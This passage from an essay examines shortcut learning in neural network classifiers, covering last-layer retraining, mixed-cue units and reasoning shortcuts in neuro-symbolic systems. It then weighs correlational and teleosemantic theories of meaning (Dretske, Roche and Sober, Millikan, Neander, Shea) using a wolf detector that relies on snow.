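A new last layer can also succeed by using features that the network learned for some other purpose. Kirichenko and colleagues tested for this with pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, which had a simple digit at the top and a harder target below. When the two always agreed in training, the networks relied on the top digit and got every picture in the worst group wrong. When the target was another digit, a new last layer identified it with about 99% accuracy. But a new last layer on a network trained only on the top digits reached 92%, so most of that accuracy did not require the network to have learned anything about the target.

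With cars and trucks as the target, the new layer did about equally well on both networks, scoring 61% on the one trained only on digits. There was therefore no sign that the network trained on complete pictures had learned to recognise vehicles, which fits Shah and colleagues' conclusion that networks can ignore a harder cue. When 1% or 5% of the training pictures broke the correlation, the networks trained on complete pictures did better than the comparison in every version. The earlier layers can therefore learn about the target from a few conflict cases, even when the output still favours the correlate.

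The last layer also explains only part of the preference for texture over shape. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained only a new last layer on repainted ImageNet pictures, the share of shape answers rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, a much smaller increase than Geirhos and colleagues got by training the whole network on such pictures.

### Units that mix the two cues

A new last layer can reduce the weight on a feature that responds only to the background, but it can't separate two cues that the earlier layers have combined into one number. Le and colleagues found features that combined cues in this way in a network trained to distinguish malignant skin lesions from benign ones. Nearly half of the benign pictures showed a coloured patch attached to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones did. They added patches to some malignant pictures by computer to create the missing group.

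| Group | Labelled "malignant", ordinary training | Labelled "malignant", new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 5.7% | 22.3% |
| Benign, patch | 0% | 4.2% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, added patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The rise in worst-group accuracy that Le and colleagues report, from 64.4% to 85.8%, is weak evidence that the network relied less on patches. The original network missed about a third of the cancers whether or not there was a patch. Only about 12% of its training pictures showed cancers, which alone could have made it rarely output "malignant". Fitting the last layer to equal groups also balanced the two labels, which probably had much the same effect as lowering the threshold for "malignant": the network found more cancers and raised more false alarms.

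The last row shows that, after retraining, the patch made a "malignant" output less common for benign lesions but more common for malignant ones. The patches on benign lesions were real and those on malignant lesions were added by computer, so the new layer may have learned to treat traces of the editing as a sign of cancer, though the study did not test this.

Le and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture activated each unit (artificial neuron) feeding the last layer. Some units responded mainly to the patch and some only to the lesion. Others responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when one was present. Each of these mixed units is a small disjunctive detector. The new last layer gave 96% of the units a weight of zero but kept some of the mixed ones. The evidence comes from example pictures, and the researchers caution that the maps may be inaccurate.

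Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, replaced this inspection by eye with a "neuron spurious score", which measures how much a neuron depends on the spurious feature. They found that networks partly separate spurious features from the others, to a degree that depends on the network's design. They conclude that the assumptions behind existing remedies are incomplete.

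Later tests also found limits to last-layer retraining. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the smallest groups between training and testing, for example which species appeared on the unusual background. Last-layer retraining then worked much less well on coloured digits, and most of the methods compared lost worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. A group such as "waterbird on land" therefore contains easier and harder cases, and a detector's firing rate in that group depends on the mix.

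Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared remedies when data were scarce and the correlation was very strong, even in the pictures used to choose settings. Methods that use explanations of a network's decisions generally did better than last-layer retraining and similar approaches. The most consistent method, which Bender helped to develop, adds edited pictures to the training data. Many of the other methods need someone to label the groups first, and there were too few conflict cases to choose settings reliably.

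### When a logical rule uses the symbols

In all the cases so far, the training labels described what was in the picture, so enough conflict cases could have corrected the detector. Conflict cases cannot correct it when the labels describe only an action that follows from what is in the picture.

Neuro-symbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit logical rules. The network turns a picture into symbols such as "pedestrian" and "red light", and the rules derive a decision from them. Developers often train the whole system only on the correct decisions, because labelling every object is expensive. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) reviews what can go wrong. A system has a reasoning shortcut when its decisions are correct and follow the rules, but its symbols do not match the things they are supposed to stand for.

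The main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go. The table shows three ways the network could use the two symbols.

| On the road | Intended symbols | Swapped symbols | Merged symbols | Action in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | none | none | go |
| Red light only | "red light" | "pedestrian" | "red light" | stop |
| Pedestrian only | "pedestrian" | "red light" | "red light" | stop |
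| Both | both | both | "red light" | stop |

The merged network outputs "red light" for either cue and never outputs "pedestrian", so its "red light" symbol has a disjunctive profile. In the swapped network, each symbol has the profile that the other should have. Both networks always choose the right action, so training does not correct either of them.

The table already includes both conflict cases, a red light without a pedestrian and a pedestrian without a red light. In the wolves and snow example, conflict cases were missing or rare. In this example, they could make up half of the training data without helping, because both are labeled "stop". Someone has to check the symbols as well as the car's actions to discover the problem.

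### When reasoning shortcuts exist, and how many there are

According to Marconato and colleagues, reasoning shortcuts are possible when different combinations of symbols lead to the same decision and the network is flexible enough to learn the wrong assignment. Even unlimited data would then not be enough to identify the intended symbols. If the rule gave every combination its own label, a system that always predicted the label correctly would also have the right symbols.

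Shortcuts can also be counted by hand in a small case. We assume that each picture settles which objects are present, that the training data include all four situations, and that the network can learn any assignment:

1. When the road is clear, the network must output neither symbol, because any other combination would stop the car. That leaves one choice.
2. In each of the other three situations, the network can output "pedestrian", "red light" or both, since all three lead to "stop". That leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 choices.
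3. One of the 27 assignments is the intended one, so there are 26 shortcuts.

If M combinations lead to the same decision, they multiply the number of assignments by M^M. If we add a third symbol, "green light", that the rule ignores, six combinations lead to "stop" and two lead to "go", so there are 6^6 × 2^2, or 186,624, assignments.

For larger problems, a program called countrss estimates the number before anyone trains a network. It turns the question into a logical formula and approximates how many solutions the formula has. To keep the calculation manageable, it assumes the network processes the objects separately.

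How likely training is to end in a shortcut also depends on which cues are easier to learn, so the count alone does not measure it. Marconato and colleagues cite many cases in which systems learned reasoning shortcuts under standard training, but say it is difficult to judge how often this happens in real applications.

### Ways to remove reasoning shortcuts

One remedy is to train the same network on a second task with a different rule. For example, the second rule might let an ambulance in an emergency pass a red light but still require it to stop for pedestrians. If the training data include the correct emergency action for every situation, a red light alone no longer leads to the same actions as a pedestrian. Only "pedestrian alone" and "pedestrian with red light" still lead to the same actions under both rules. The number of shortcuts falls from 26 to 3, and all three involve errors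 about the red light when a pedestrian is present.

More varied examples can also help. Marconato and colleagues describe a system that has to read two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. If its training set contains just 4 + 5 = 9 and 2 + 3 = 5, it could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 2 as 4 and 3 as 1 and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8 leaves only the correct reading.

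Designers can also restrict what the network can learn. If one part of the car's network received only the traffic light and another only the road, each symbol could depend only on its own object. The four situations would then rule out every shortcut, because a red light alone would have to trigger "red light" and a pedestrian alone would have to trigger "pedestrian". This separation is harder to arrange with an ordinary camera picture, where people and lights can appear almost anywhere.

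Another approach requires the network to reconstruct the picture from its symbols. This discourages merging, because the symbol "red light" would not be enough to tell whether to draw a light or a person. It would not prevent the network from swapping the two symbols, since the reconstruction could swap them back.

The most direct remedy is to label the objects themselves, but labels are expensive, and a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get others wrong. Using another AI model to produce the labels is cheaper but can introduce errors. Without object labels, developers can train several networks and compare their symbols. Disagreement is evidence of shortcuts, but the networks may also agree because they all learned the same one.

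### What a proof about the rule leaves open

Reasoning shortcuts matter most when someone uses the symbols for a new purpose. Suppose engineers put the merged network into an ambulance without retraining it. During an emergency, a pedestrian steps into the road and the network outputs "red light". The rule allows the ambulance to pass red lights, so it keeps going. The swapped network would make the same mistake, and would also stop unnecessarily at red lights.

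Formal verification might not catch this error. It uses automated reasoning to prove that a system has a stated property, such as "whenever there is a pedestrian, the vehicle stops". A computer cannot check that sentence against a picture without a definition of "pedestrian". In neuro-symbolic verification, a trained network supplies the definition, so the proof applies only to what that network labels "pedestrian". The property holds trivially for the merged network because it never outputs that label.

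The error can also hide a fault in a second system. Suppose engineers want to prove that a car stops for pedestrians, and they use the swapped network to define "pedestrian". The car stops at red lights but ignores pedestrians. The network outputs "pedestrian" only when there is a red light, with or without a person. The car stops in all those cases, so the proof succeeds, even though the car would drive into a pedestrian at a green light.

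The proof is valid, but to conclude anything about people on the road, the engineers must also assume that the symbol "pedestrian" appears whenever a pedestrian is there. They cannot derive this assumption from the traffic rule, so they have to test it on pictures with labelled pedestrians, including pictures with no red light.

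## What correlation alone implies about meaning

To prove that the car stops for people, the engineers had to assume that the symbol "pedestrian" appears whenever a pedestrian does. Some philosophers have proposed that meaning depends only on this kind of correlation. If a wolf detector relies on snow, most of their theories imply that "wolf" means snow, or something closer to the detector, such as white texture in the image.

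### Dretske's requirement of certainty

In Dretske's 1981 theory, a signal carries the information that something is F only if the probability that it is F is 1 given the signal and less than 1 without it. For example, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading makes this certain.

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a thing is F and the information that it is G, at 0.91 each, without carrying the information that it is both. Information could also be lost along a chain of copies even though every copy met the threshold. Finally, any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary.

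In *Probability and information*, Suppes objects that real instruments never reach this standard. Particle counters miss some particles and register others that aren't there, yet physicists learn from them. Suppes also sees nothing wrong with information decaying as people copy it, since we expect that. Dretske answers such worries by arguing that we always hold some conditions fixed. The spring in a gauge could break, but we ignore that possibility when we interpret a reading.

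In the wolf detector's training pictures, every wolf is on snow and no husky is, so "wolf" and "snow" each have a probability of 1 when the detector fires. Counting pictures alone therefore can't distinguish them. But Dretske requires a signal to depend lawfully on the condition it carries information about, so a coincidence is not enough. Suppose all the spheres in some place happen to be plastic. A brain state that depends on an object's shape then carries the information that the object is a sphere, but not that it is plastic. Similarly, the detector's output depends on snow, which is connected with wolves only because of how people collected the photographs. So even during training, the output carries information about snow and not about wolves.

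The output also carries the information that there is a wolf or a snow scene, just as any signal that a figure is a square carries the information that it is a circle or a square. Dretske's book adds a condition to single out one content. According to Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* (2019), it is roughly that the content must be logically stronger than anything else the signal makes certain. "Snow" is stronger than "wolf or snow scene", so the condition rules out the disjunction. It doesn't help us choose between snow and white texture, since neither logically implies the other.

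Information in this sense can't be false, so Dretske explains error by appealing to a training period. A child learns what a bird is from examples and corrections, and develops an internal state that responds to the information that something is a bird. From then on, the state represents birds. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the state misrepresents the aeroplane as a bird.

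A learner can come to respond to something other than what it was taught. Dretske asks why a child's concept of water isn't a concept of things containing oxygen, since all the water the child sees contains oxygen atoms. He answers that rust and air contain oxygen too, and the child doesn't call them water. Rust and air are conflict cases, and the wolf detector fails the equivalent test. It fires on huskies on snow and not on wolves on grass, so by Dretske's reasoning it has learned to represent snow.

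The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on causal theories reports two objections from Fodor. The first is that nothing clearly separates learning from having learned. This matters less for a detector, whose training ends when engineers stop changing the weights. The second is that a fox seen in poor light just before training ended would also have made the learner think "dog", so the learner might equally well have learned *dog or fox*. Similarly, a husky on snow would have set off the wolf detector on its last day of training. The engineers would have marked that output wrong, but a theory that relies on their intentions no longer explains meaning by probabilities. Dretske's later work relies on function instead.

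### A thousand pictures

If we drop the requirement of certainty, we can ask which candidate content correlates best with the output. Suppose the trained detector receives 1,000 new pictures, of which 180 show wolves on snow, 20 show wolves off snow, 100 show huskies on snow and 700 show huskies off snow. It fires on all 280 pictures with snow and no others. Since every picture shows a wolf or a husky, "wolf or husky on snow", where only the husky has to be on snow, covers the same pictures as "wolf or snow scene".

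| Candidate content | Pictures | Probability of candidate, given firing | Probability of firing, given candidate | Correlation with firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 200 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Husky on snow | 100 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Wolf or husky on snow | 300 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Snow | 280 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column is Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two things always occur together and 0 when they are unrelated. Snow has the highest score in every column, sometimes tied. Changing the mix of pictures wouldn't put the disjunction ahead, because snow scores 1 on every measure as long as the detector fires on exactly the snowy pictures. The disjunction can match that only if there are no wolves off snow.

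The disjunction can score higher than snow only if the detector also responds to wolves off snow. Suppose it fires on every snowy picture and on some of the 20 wolves off snow. Given firing, the disjunction is more probable than snow as soon as the detector fires on one of those wolves. Firing correlates more strongly with the disjunction than with snow once the detector fires on at least 10 of them. But the probability of firing is higher given snow than given the disjunction until the detector fires on all 20, when the two probabilities are equal. So the three measures can rank snow and the disjunction differently for a detector whose profile lies between proxy and disjunctive.

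The target can also correlate best with the output. Le and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, and it output "waterbird" for most waterbirds on either background and for 13.5% of landbirds on water. When the four combinations of bird and background are equally common, the output correlates at 0.78 with waterbirds, 0.53 with "waterbird or water" and 0.18 with water. If the output means whichever of these it correlates with best, it means *waterbird*, and it misrepresents some landbirds on water. That seems right, and it requires no facts about what the builders intended.

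The probability of a target given that the detector fires can never be higher than that of a disjunction that includes the target, because every wolf counts as "a wolf or a husky on snow". The probability of firing given the disjunction, however, is a weighted average of the probabilities for its two parts, which is why 0.93 lies between 0.90 and 1.00. The detector is therefore more likely to fire given the target than given the disjunction whenever it fires on a larger share of wolves than of huskies on snow.

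### Content as the best statistical match

Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, uses comparisons of this kind to explain misrepresentation. In this theory, a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it. Usher measures this by mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing tells us about another. Artiga and Sebastián restate the theory as two conditions. For a symbol to represent wolves, wolves must make that symbol more probable than anything else does, and the symbol must make wolves more probable than any other symbol does. Under such conditions, a fox can occasionally trigger a symbol that means *dog*.

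Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, argues that such errors are a normal result of noisy processing and don't require a malfunction. Usher also holds that content depends on how a system responds now, whatever its history. In one experiment, researchers trained monkeys to recognise cats and then gave them a task that depended on different features. Some brain cells that had responded to cats began responding to animals with long legs, and Usher concludes that what those cells represented had changed. On this view, engineers who fit a new last layer to a wolf detector may change what its "wolf" output means as well as its accuracy.

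These theories have serious difficulty with systems that are wrong very often. Artiga and Sebastián describe predators that avoid honeybees and are fooled by droneflies, harmless insects that look like bees. Suppose a bee and a dronefly are equally likely to trigger the predator's alarm, and droneflies are more common. The alarm can't mean *bee* on Usher's theory, because bees don't trigger it better than droneflies. If the bees evolved to look slightly less typical, droneflies would trigger it better. But if the alarm meant *dronefly*, it would be hard to explain why the predator avoids harmless food. In the example of the 1,000 pictures, huskies on snow are like the droneflies, because they set off the detector every time, while wolves do so only 90% of the time.

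A theory based on frequencies also has to specify which pictures count, because wolves and snow fit the detector's output equally well in the training pictures but not in the later ones. Isaac (2018) suggests that misrepresentation might arise when a system violates information theory's assumption of ergodicity, roughly that a long enough sample has the same statistics as its source. This could explain how a symbol that fitted its training conditions becomes wrong later, but not whether the symbol had meant *wolf* or *snow*, since both fitted equally well in training.

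### What Roche and Sober require of a theory

Roche and Sober ask whether any theory based only on probabilities and causes can solve both the disjunction problem and the distality problem. They set very low standards so that a theory's failure can't be blamed on the standards being too strict.

The test for the disjunction problem uses two things that can't both be present, such as a wolf and a husky on snow, each of which sometimes accompanies the output. The candidate contents are the wolf, the husky on snow, and the disjunction of the two. A theory passes if, for at least one possible set of probabilities, it gives *wolf* as the content and excludes the other two.

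For the distality problem, they consider a chain of causes. In the wolf detector's case, cold weather might lead to snow, snow to white texture in the image, and white texture to the output. They assume that each link raises the probability of all the later ones and screens off the earlier ones. Once we know whether the texture is there, for example, learning whether there was snow doesn't change the probability of the output. A theory passes if, for at least one such chain, it gives *snow* as the content and excludes both the weather and the texture.

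Each of the eight basic theories gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a candidate to be the content of the detector's output. Two of them are equivalent, because if the output raises the probability of snow, snow also raises the probability of the output. The table combines these two.

| A candidate is the content if and only if | Disjunction problem | Distality problem |
|---|---|---|
| the output makes it certain | fails | fails |
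| it makes the output certain | passes | fails |
| it and the output raise each other's probability | passes | fails |
| it is the most probable candidate, given the output | fails | passes |
| the output is more probable given it than given any other candidate | passes | fails |
| the output raises its probability by the largest amount | passes | fails |
| it raises the output's probability by the largest amount | passes | fails |

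Roche and Sober treat these seven theories as distinct, but two are equivalent, which leaves six. "The output is more probable given it" and "it raises the output's probability by the largest amount" always give the same answer, because the second figure is the first minus the output's overall probability. This doesn't affect their result that no theory on the list passes both tests.

### Why each kind of theory fails

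The theories are of four kinds, depending on whether they require certainty, an increase in probability, the highest probability or the largest increase.

If an output can mean only what it guarantees, "wolf" can't mean *wolf* when it sometimes occurs for a husky on snow. Nor can it mean *snow* without also meaning *white texture*. The detector responds to snow only through its texture, so if it sometimes output "wolf" without the texture, snow would make no difference to those outputs. Some would then occur without snow, and "wolf" wouldn't guarantee snow either.

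If an increase in probability is enough for meaning, all three links in the chain qualify, since each makes the output more probable. *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* (Sober, Shapiro and Roche, 2018) points out that such a theory allows for error. It can also exclude a disjunction, but only in special cases. In Roche and Sober's example, the output raises the probability of the target from 0.175 to 0.392 but lowers that of the disjunction from 0.824 to 0.608, because the other disjunct is common and seldom accompanies the output. With a shortcut, the output makes the other disjunct more probable. When the snow detector fires, the probability of a husky on snow rises from 0.10 to 0.36.

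If the content is the most probable candidate given the output, the disjunction is always more probable than the target, but snow can be more probable than the texture. In Roche and Sober's example of a causal chain, the middle link has a probability of 0.68 given the output, compared with 0.64 for the distant cause and 0.63 for the nearest one. The nearest cause makes the output much more likely, but the output often occurs without it, and the middle link is more common. This kind of theory favours broad contents, which helps it select more distant causes but also prevents it from ruling out disjunctions.

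If a detector's output means whatever raises its probability the most, then it means its nearest cause, which here is white texture rather than snow. Let t be the overall probability of white texture, and let s be its probability given snow. Since snow affects the output only through the texture, the increase due to snow equals the increase due to the texture multiplied by (s − t)/(1 − t). Snow sometimes fails to produce the texture, so s and the fraction are both less than 1, and snow raises the output's probability less than the texture does.

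For example, suppose the detector responds to white texture. Of the 280 snowy pictures, 266 look white and 14 are in blue shadow. Another 10 pictures show huskies on pale sand that looks white, so the texture appears in 276 of the 1,000 pictures. The texture raises the probability that the detector fires from 0.276 to 1, an increase of 0.724. Snow raises it only to 0.95, an increase of 0.674, which is 93% as much. Whatever the numbers, the texture raises the probability more than snow does, as long as snow affects the detector only through the texture and sometimes fails to produce it.

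### The 240 hybrids

Roche and Sober also combine the seven conditions in the table. There are 120 ways to choose two or more of them. For each choice, a theory can require a candidate to meet either all the chosen conditions or at least one, which makes 240 hybrids.

If a hybrid requires a candidate to meet all of its conditions, it has the weaknesses of each. "Most probable given the output" rules out *wolf* in favour of the disjunction. Four of the other conditions rule out *snow* whenever snow affects the output through the texture. The only hybrid that includes none of these five conditions combines "the output makes it certain" with "they raise each other's probability", and it rules out *wolf* because the output doesn't make *wolf* certain.

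Hybrids that require a candidate to meet only one of their conditions admit too much. A hybrid admits the disjunction if it includes "most probable given the output", and it admits the texture if it includes an increase in probability or any condition that compares how strongly candidates and output support each other. The only remaining hybrid, "the output makes the candidate certain, or the candidate makes the output certain", can't admit *snow* without also admitting *white texture*.

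### Three possible replies

A defender of these theories could weaken them by making their conditions only sufficient or only necessary for content. If a condition is only sufficient, it never excludes anything, so it can't solve either problem. If it is only necessary, the results are the same as in the table.

Another reply is to use a better statistic. When Fodor argued that a symbol always correlates best with a disjunction, "correlation" meant the probability of the cause given the symbol. Pearson's coefficient isn't always highest for the disjunction, as the Waterbirds figures show. Roche and Sober prove that it can handle the disjunction problem, but also that it is always highest for the nearest cause in the chain. In the example with pale sand, firing has a correlation of 0.94 with snow and 1 with white texture. Mutual information has the same problem, because a cause that acts only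 through a nearer one can't share more information with the output than the nearer one does (the data processing inequality).

Roche and Sober find one reply promising, which is to change how we measure an increase in probability. They try a measure that squares the candidate's probability given the output and subtracts the square of its probability without it. A theory that uses this measure passes both tests. They don't think it is the right theory, since nothing explains why we should square the probabilities rather than cube them. It also fails a stricter version of the disjunction problem, in which both the wolf and the husky on snow must make the output more probable. They take it only as a sign that theories of this type have unexplored options.

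The stricter version is the one that matters for shortcuts, because a detector that relies on snow is more likely to fire when shown a husky on snow. A theory that passed the original disjunction test fails this version. On that theory, the content is whatever the output makes more probable by the largest amount. The increases for the wolf (0.44) and the husky on snow (0.26) add up to the increase for the disjunction (0.70), so the disjunction's increase is larger than either one whenever both are positive. Pearson's coefficient and the probability of firing can still favour the target, but they also favour nearer causes.

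### Why white texture is hard to exclude

A correlation theory that avoids the meaning "wolf or snow scene" is therefore likely to imply that the output means *white texture in the image*. Good detectors have the same problem. If a detector recognised wolves by their faces and bodies, its output would mean a wolf-like pattern of pixels, and would be correct when the image showed a convincing painting of a wolf. The good and bad detectors would represent different patterns, but neither would represent an animal.

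Some philosophers try to limit what a symbol could mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory applies only to natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances. On this theory, a symbol means the kind whose members trigger it in the largest share of the system's encounters with them. If one kind triggers it in four of six encounters, another in three of three and a third in one of four, the symbol means the second kind, even though the first has triggered it more times.

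In the example of the 1,000 pictures, the detector fires on 90% of wolves and 12.5% of huskies. If wolves and huskies are the only natural kinds present, "wolf" means *wolf*, even though the animal has no effect on the detector's output. If snow also counts as a natural kind, "wolf" means *snow*. The meaning therefore depends more on what counts as a natural kind than on the statistics. Artiga and Sebastián add that if patterns of light count as natural kinds, the distality problem returns, and if they don't, the theory wrongly implies that nothing could ever represent them.

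Chris Eliasmith, whose theory is close to Usher's, would exclude causes linked to the symbol by an internal computation. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this doesn't exclude near causes outside the system, such as light or things that merely look like faces. White texture in an image file is also outside the detector, so it would remain a candidate for what the detector's output means.

Artiga and Sebastián conclude that a theory of content probably needs the idea of function, because a state can correlate best with a near pattern and still have the function of representing something further away. Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, combines function with correlation. On this account, a state's function first narrows the candidates to things in the environment that could help explain one of the system's abilities, and the state represents the candidate with which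 it shares the most mutual information. What "wolf" means would then depend partly on which ability we are trying to explain. *Wolf* is a candidate if that ability is telling wolves from huskies, but this detector doesn't have that ability.

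## What training history, causal dependence and use imply about meaning

Unlike correlations, functions provide a standard of correctness, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. A pineal gland that no longer secretes melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Theories that base content on functions are called teleosemantics. Most of them define a thing's function as the past effect that explains why things of its type exist now. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping kept animals alive, so only pumping is their function. A wolf detector did not evolve, but training is similar to evolution because it strengthens the weights that bring the output closer to the labels.

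### Two answers from one history

The detector's snow-sensitive weights grew because snow predicted the label "wolf", which annotators gave to pictures because there were wolves in them. If the detector's function comes from the annotators' reason for the label, its output "wolf" means *wolf* and is false of a picture of a husky on snow. If its function comes from the feature that the weights picked up, the output means *snow* and is true of that picture.

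Philosophers have argued about the same problem in frogs. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, including a pellet rolled past it. Fodor objected that natural selection can't favor a fly detector over a detector of small, dark, moving things if flies and such things always go together in the frog's pond. The usual reply is that only some features cause survival, as the heart's pumping does. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories points out that both features played a causal role here, because ancestral frogs got food by responding to small, dark, moving things. The response and the food both helped the mechanism spread.

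The detector differs from the frog because the frog responds to properties that flies have, such as being small, dark and moving, whereas snow is not a property of wolves. Suppose two teams use the same photographs, in which every wolf is on snow and no husky is. One team wants a wolf detector and labels the pictures with wolves "1", while the other wants a snow detector and labels the pictures with snow "1". The two sets of labels are identical, so if the teams also use the same starting weights and settings, they get identical detectors. If content depends on the reason for the labels, these detectors have different contents, even though no test of the detectors themselves could tell them apart. If content depends on what the weights respond to, both have the content *snow*.

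### Recruitment by learning

Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. The snow in the current photograph triggers the detector's output. The structuring cause is whatever explains why a snow-sensitive state came to control that output. As the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises the theory, a state represents C if and only if learning recruited it for indicating C and for causing a certain movement. For a detector, producing the label can take the place of the movement.

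Buckner (2022) argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that Dretske's theory faces a dilemma over what "indicating" means. If a state indicates only what it guarantees, its content is fairly definite, but errors can't happen during learning. Yet learners do make mistakes, their cues are seldom perfect, and people go on improving their skills for decades. If a state can indicate something without guaranteeing it, errors are easy to explain, but the state then indicates many things to different degrees. For example, the state that makes a bird peck might indicate houseflies, flies in general, prey, and small dark specks. The reward can't single out one of these because it is correlated with all of them.

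Both the strict and the loose reading cause problems for the snow detector. If a few training photographs show snow without a wolf, snow no longer guarantees a wolf. On the strict reading, "wolf" then means *snow* or *white texture*, and the output for the husky is true. On the loose reading, the detector's state indicates wolves, snow and white texture, and learning could have recruited it for any of them.

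Dretske also worried about near causes. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into the low-oxygen mud they need. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can draw them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. The magnets then misrepresent if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. In 1986 Dretske proposed that only creatures that can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing represent it determinately, because no fixed list of near causes could then be the content. Loewer replied that learning ends at death, so the list is finite. A classifier's learning ends with its last weight update, so its list is short and engineers could in principle write it down.

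### What users need and what the detector responds to

In Ruth Millikan's theory, the content of a state depends on its consumer, the system that uses it. The content is the condition that had to hold for the state to help the consumer on the past occasions that explain why the consumer exists. The state that makes a frog snap at something represents *frog food*, because snapping helped the frog's digestive system only when there was food there. If a wildlife team has relied on the detector to decide when to send out rangers, the output "wolf" helped only when there was a wolf, so it means *wolf* even if the detector responds only to snow.

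Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with an imaginary creature, the kimu, that is much like the snow detector. Kimu enjoy the sight of red, so they climb a hill every morning to watch the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state that red causes in a kimu represents the absence of snorf, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag there.

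Millikan accepts this result and distinguishes what a state represents from what causes it. Tortoises can't see that a plant is nutritious, but Millikan thinks they can still represent it as food. Carolyn Price adds that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing the sunrise. That defence is weaker for the detector, because its builders' reasons for wanting to find wolves explain why they trained it, but snow better explains what it does with any particular photograph.

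Karen Neander's theory gives the opposite answer because it starts from the system that produces the state. A perceptual state represents C if selection favoured the system for producing that state in response to C, so C must be one of the state's causes. The frog's eyes and brain can't respond to nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured them for doing so. The frog therefore represents *something small, dark and moving*. Similarly, a pure snow detector can't respond to wolves, so its output can't mean *wolf*.

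Neander's theory can also exclude near causes, which purely statistical theories struggle to do. On her theory, the output means *snow* because the detector responds to white texture as a means of responding to snow, and not the other way round. The output is therefore false of a husky on pale sand but true of a husky on snow.

Most builders would call the husky on snow a mistake too. Neander could reply that the theory covers only perceptual states and richer concepts such as *wolf* need a further account. The theory has more trouble with a detector that responds to either cue. Training strengthened its responses to both wolves and snow, and neither response is a means to the other, so under the theory its output most naturally means the disjunction *wolf or snow scene*.

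### Which correlation explains success

Shea (2018) applies a function theory to trained neural networks in *Representation in Cognitive Science*. He calls an outcome a task function if a system produces it in a range of conditions and evolution, learning from feedback or an organism's survival has reinforced it. Of the things an internal state correlates with, it represents the one that most directly explains how the system achieves this outcome.

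Shea illustrates this with a toy robot that moves along a workbench to a charging point. One of its internal states correlates with its position and, because light falls on the bench from one side, also with brightness. Position directly explains how the robot reaches the charger, whereas brightness explains it only if we add that brightness correlates with position. The state therefore represents position. By the same reasoning, the detector's "wolf" output means *wolf*. Its correlation with wolves directly explains its success at finding them, while its correlation with snow explains that success only if we add that the wolves were on snow.

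Shea suggests asking which correlation would most improve performance if it were stronger, though this test is fallible. A pure snow detector already correlates perfectly with snow, so that correlation can't be strengthened. If a few training photographs show wolves without snow or snow without wolves, a perfect correlation with wolves would make the detector right about those too. Shea also argues that arbitrary disjunctions seldom figure in causal explanations, which makes the disjunction a poor candidate for the output's meaning. If a frog's ancestors ate three species of fly, the fact that they ate flies explains their success better than a list of the three species does.

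Unlike Neander, Shea does not require a state to respond to what it represents, and he accepts that the kimu represent the snorf-free direction. His theory therefore allows a detector to represent wolves even if it cannot tell a wolf from a husky.

It is less clear that the detector's task was finding wolves. Shea notes that money can reinforce a person's behaviour, and that we can use this to explain the behaviour without explaining why money is rewarding. Agreement with the labels reinforced the detector's outputs, so the content of an output might be *picture that an annotator labelled "wolf"*. The difference hardly matters if the labels are accurate, but Mount Sinai's labelling software counted possible pneumonia as positive. A network trained on those labels might have the function of finding X-rays whose reports mention pneumonia, whether or not the patient had it. We could appeal to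 the builders' intention to detect the disease, but Shea doesn't count intentions as a source of content that a system has independently of people.

### A detector with no history

All these function theories imply that history matters to meaning even when it makes no difference to how a system works now. The standard objection is based on Swampman, an imaginary exact copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson that forms by chance when particles collide. Swampman talks and acts like Davidson, but most of these theories imply that it has no thoughts, because no past selection gave its brain states functions. Many people find that hard to believe.

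Dretske replies by imagining that a storm in a junkyard assembles a replica of an old car. The replica's fuel gauge doesn't move with the fuel, but it would be wrong to call the gauge broken, since it was never supposed to do anything. Shea weakens this conclusion by allowing a system made by chance to acquire functions as soon as it learns from feedback. But if a random number generator happened to produce the snow detector's weights, that detector would learn nothing in use and would have no content until someone trained it. An engineer's copy of a trained detector is different, because the original's training explains why the copy has those weights.

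People's intuitions about Swampman may depend on its seeming conscious, and nobody has to think that an image classifier is conscious. The example of the two teams is therefore a better test of whether a detector's history affects its content. Anyone who thinks that identical detectors must have the same internal content has to reject any theory on which the reason for the labels determines that content.

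### Which link depends on which

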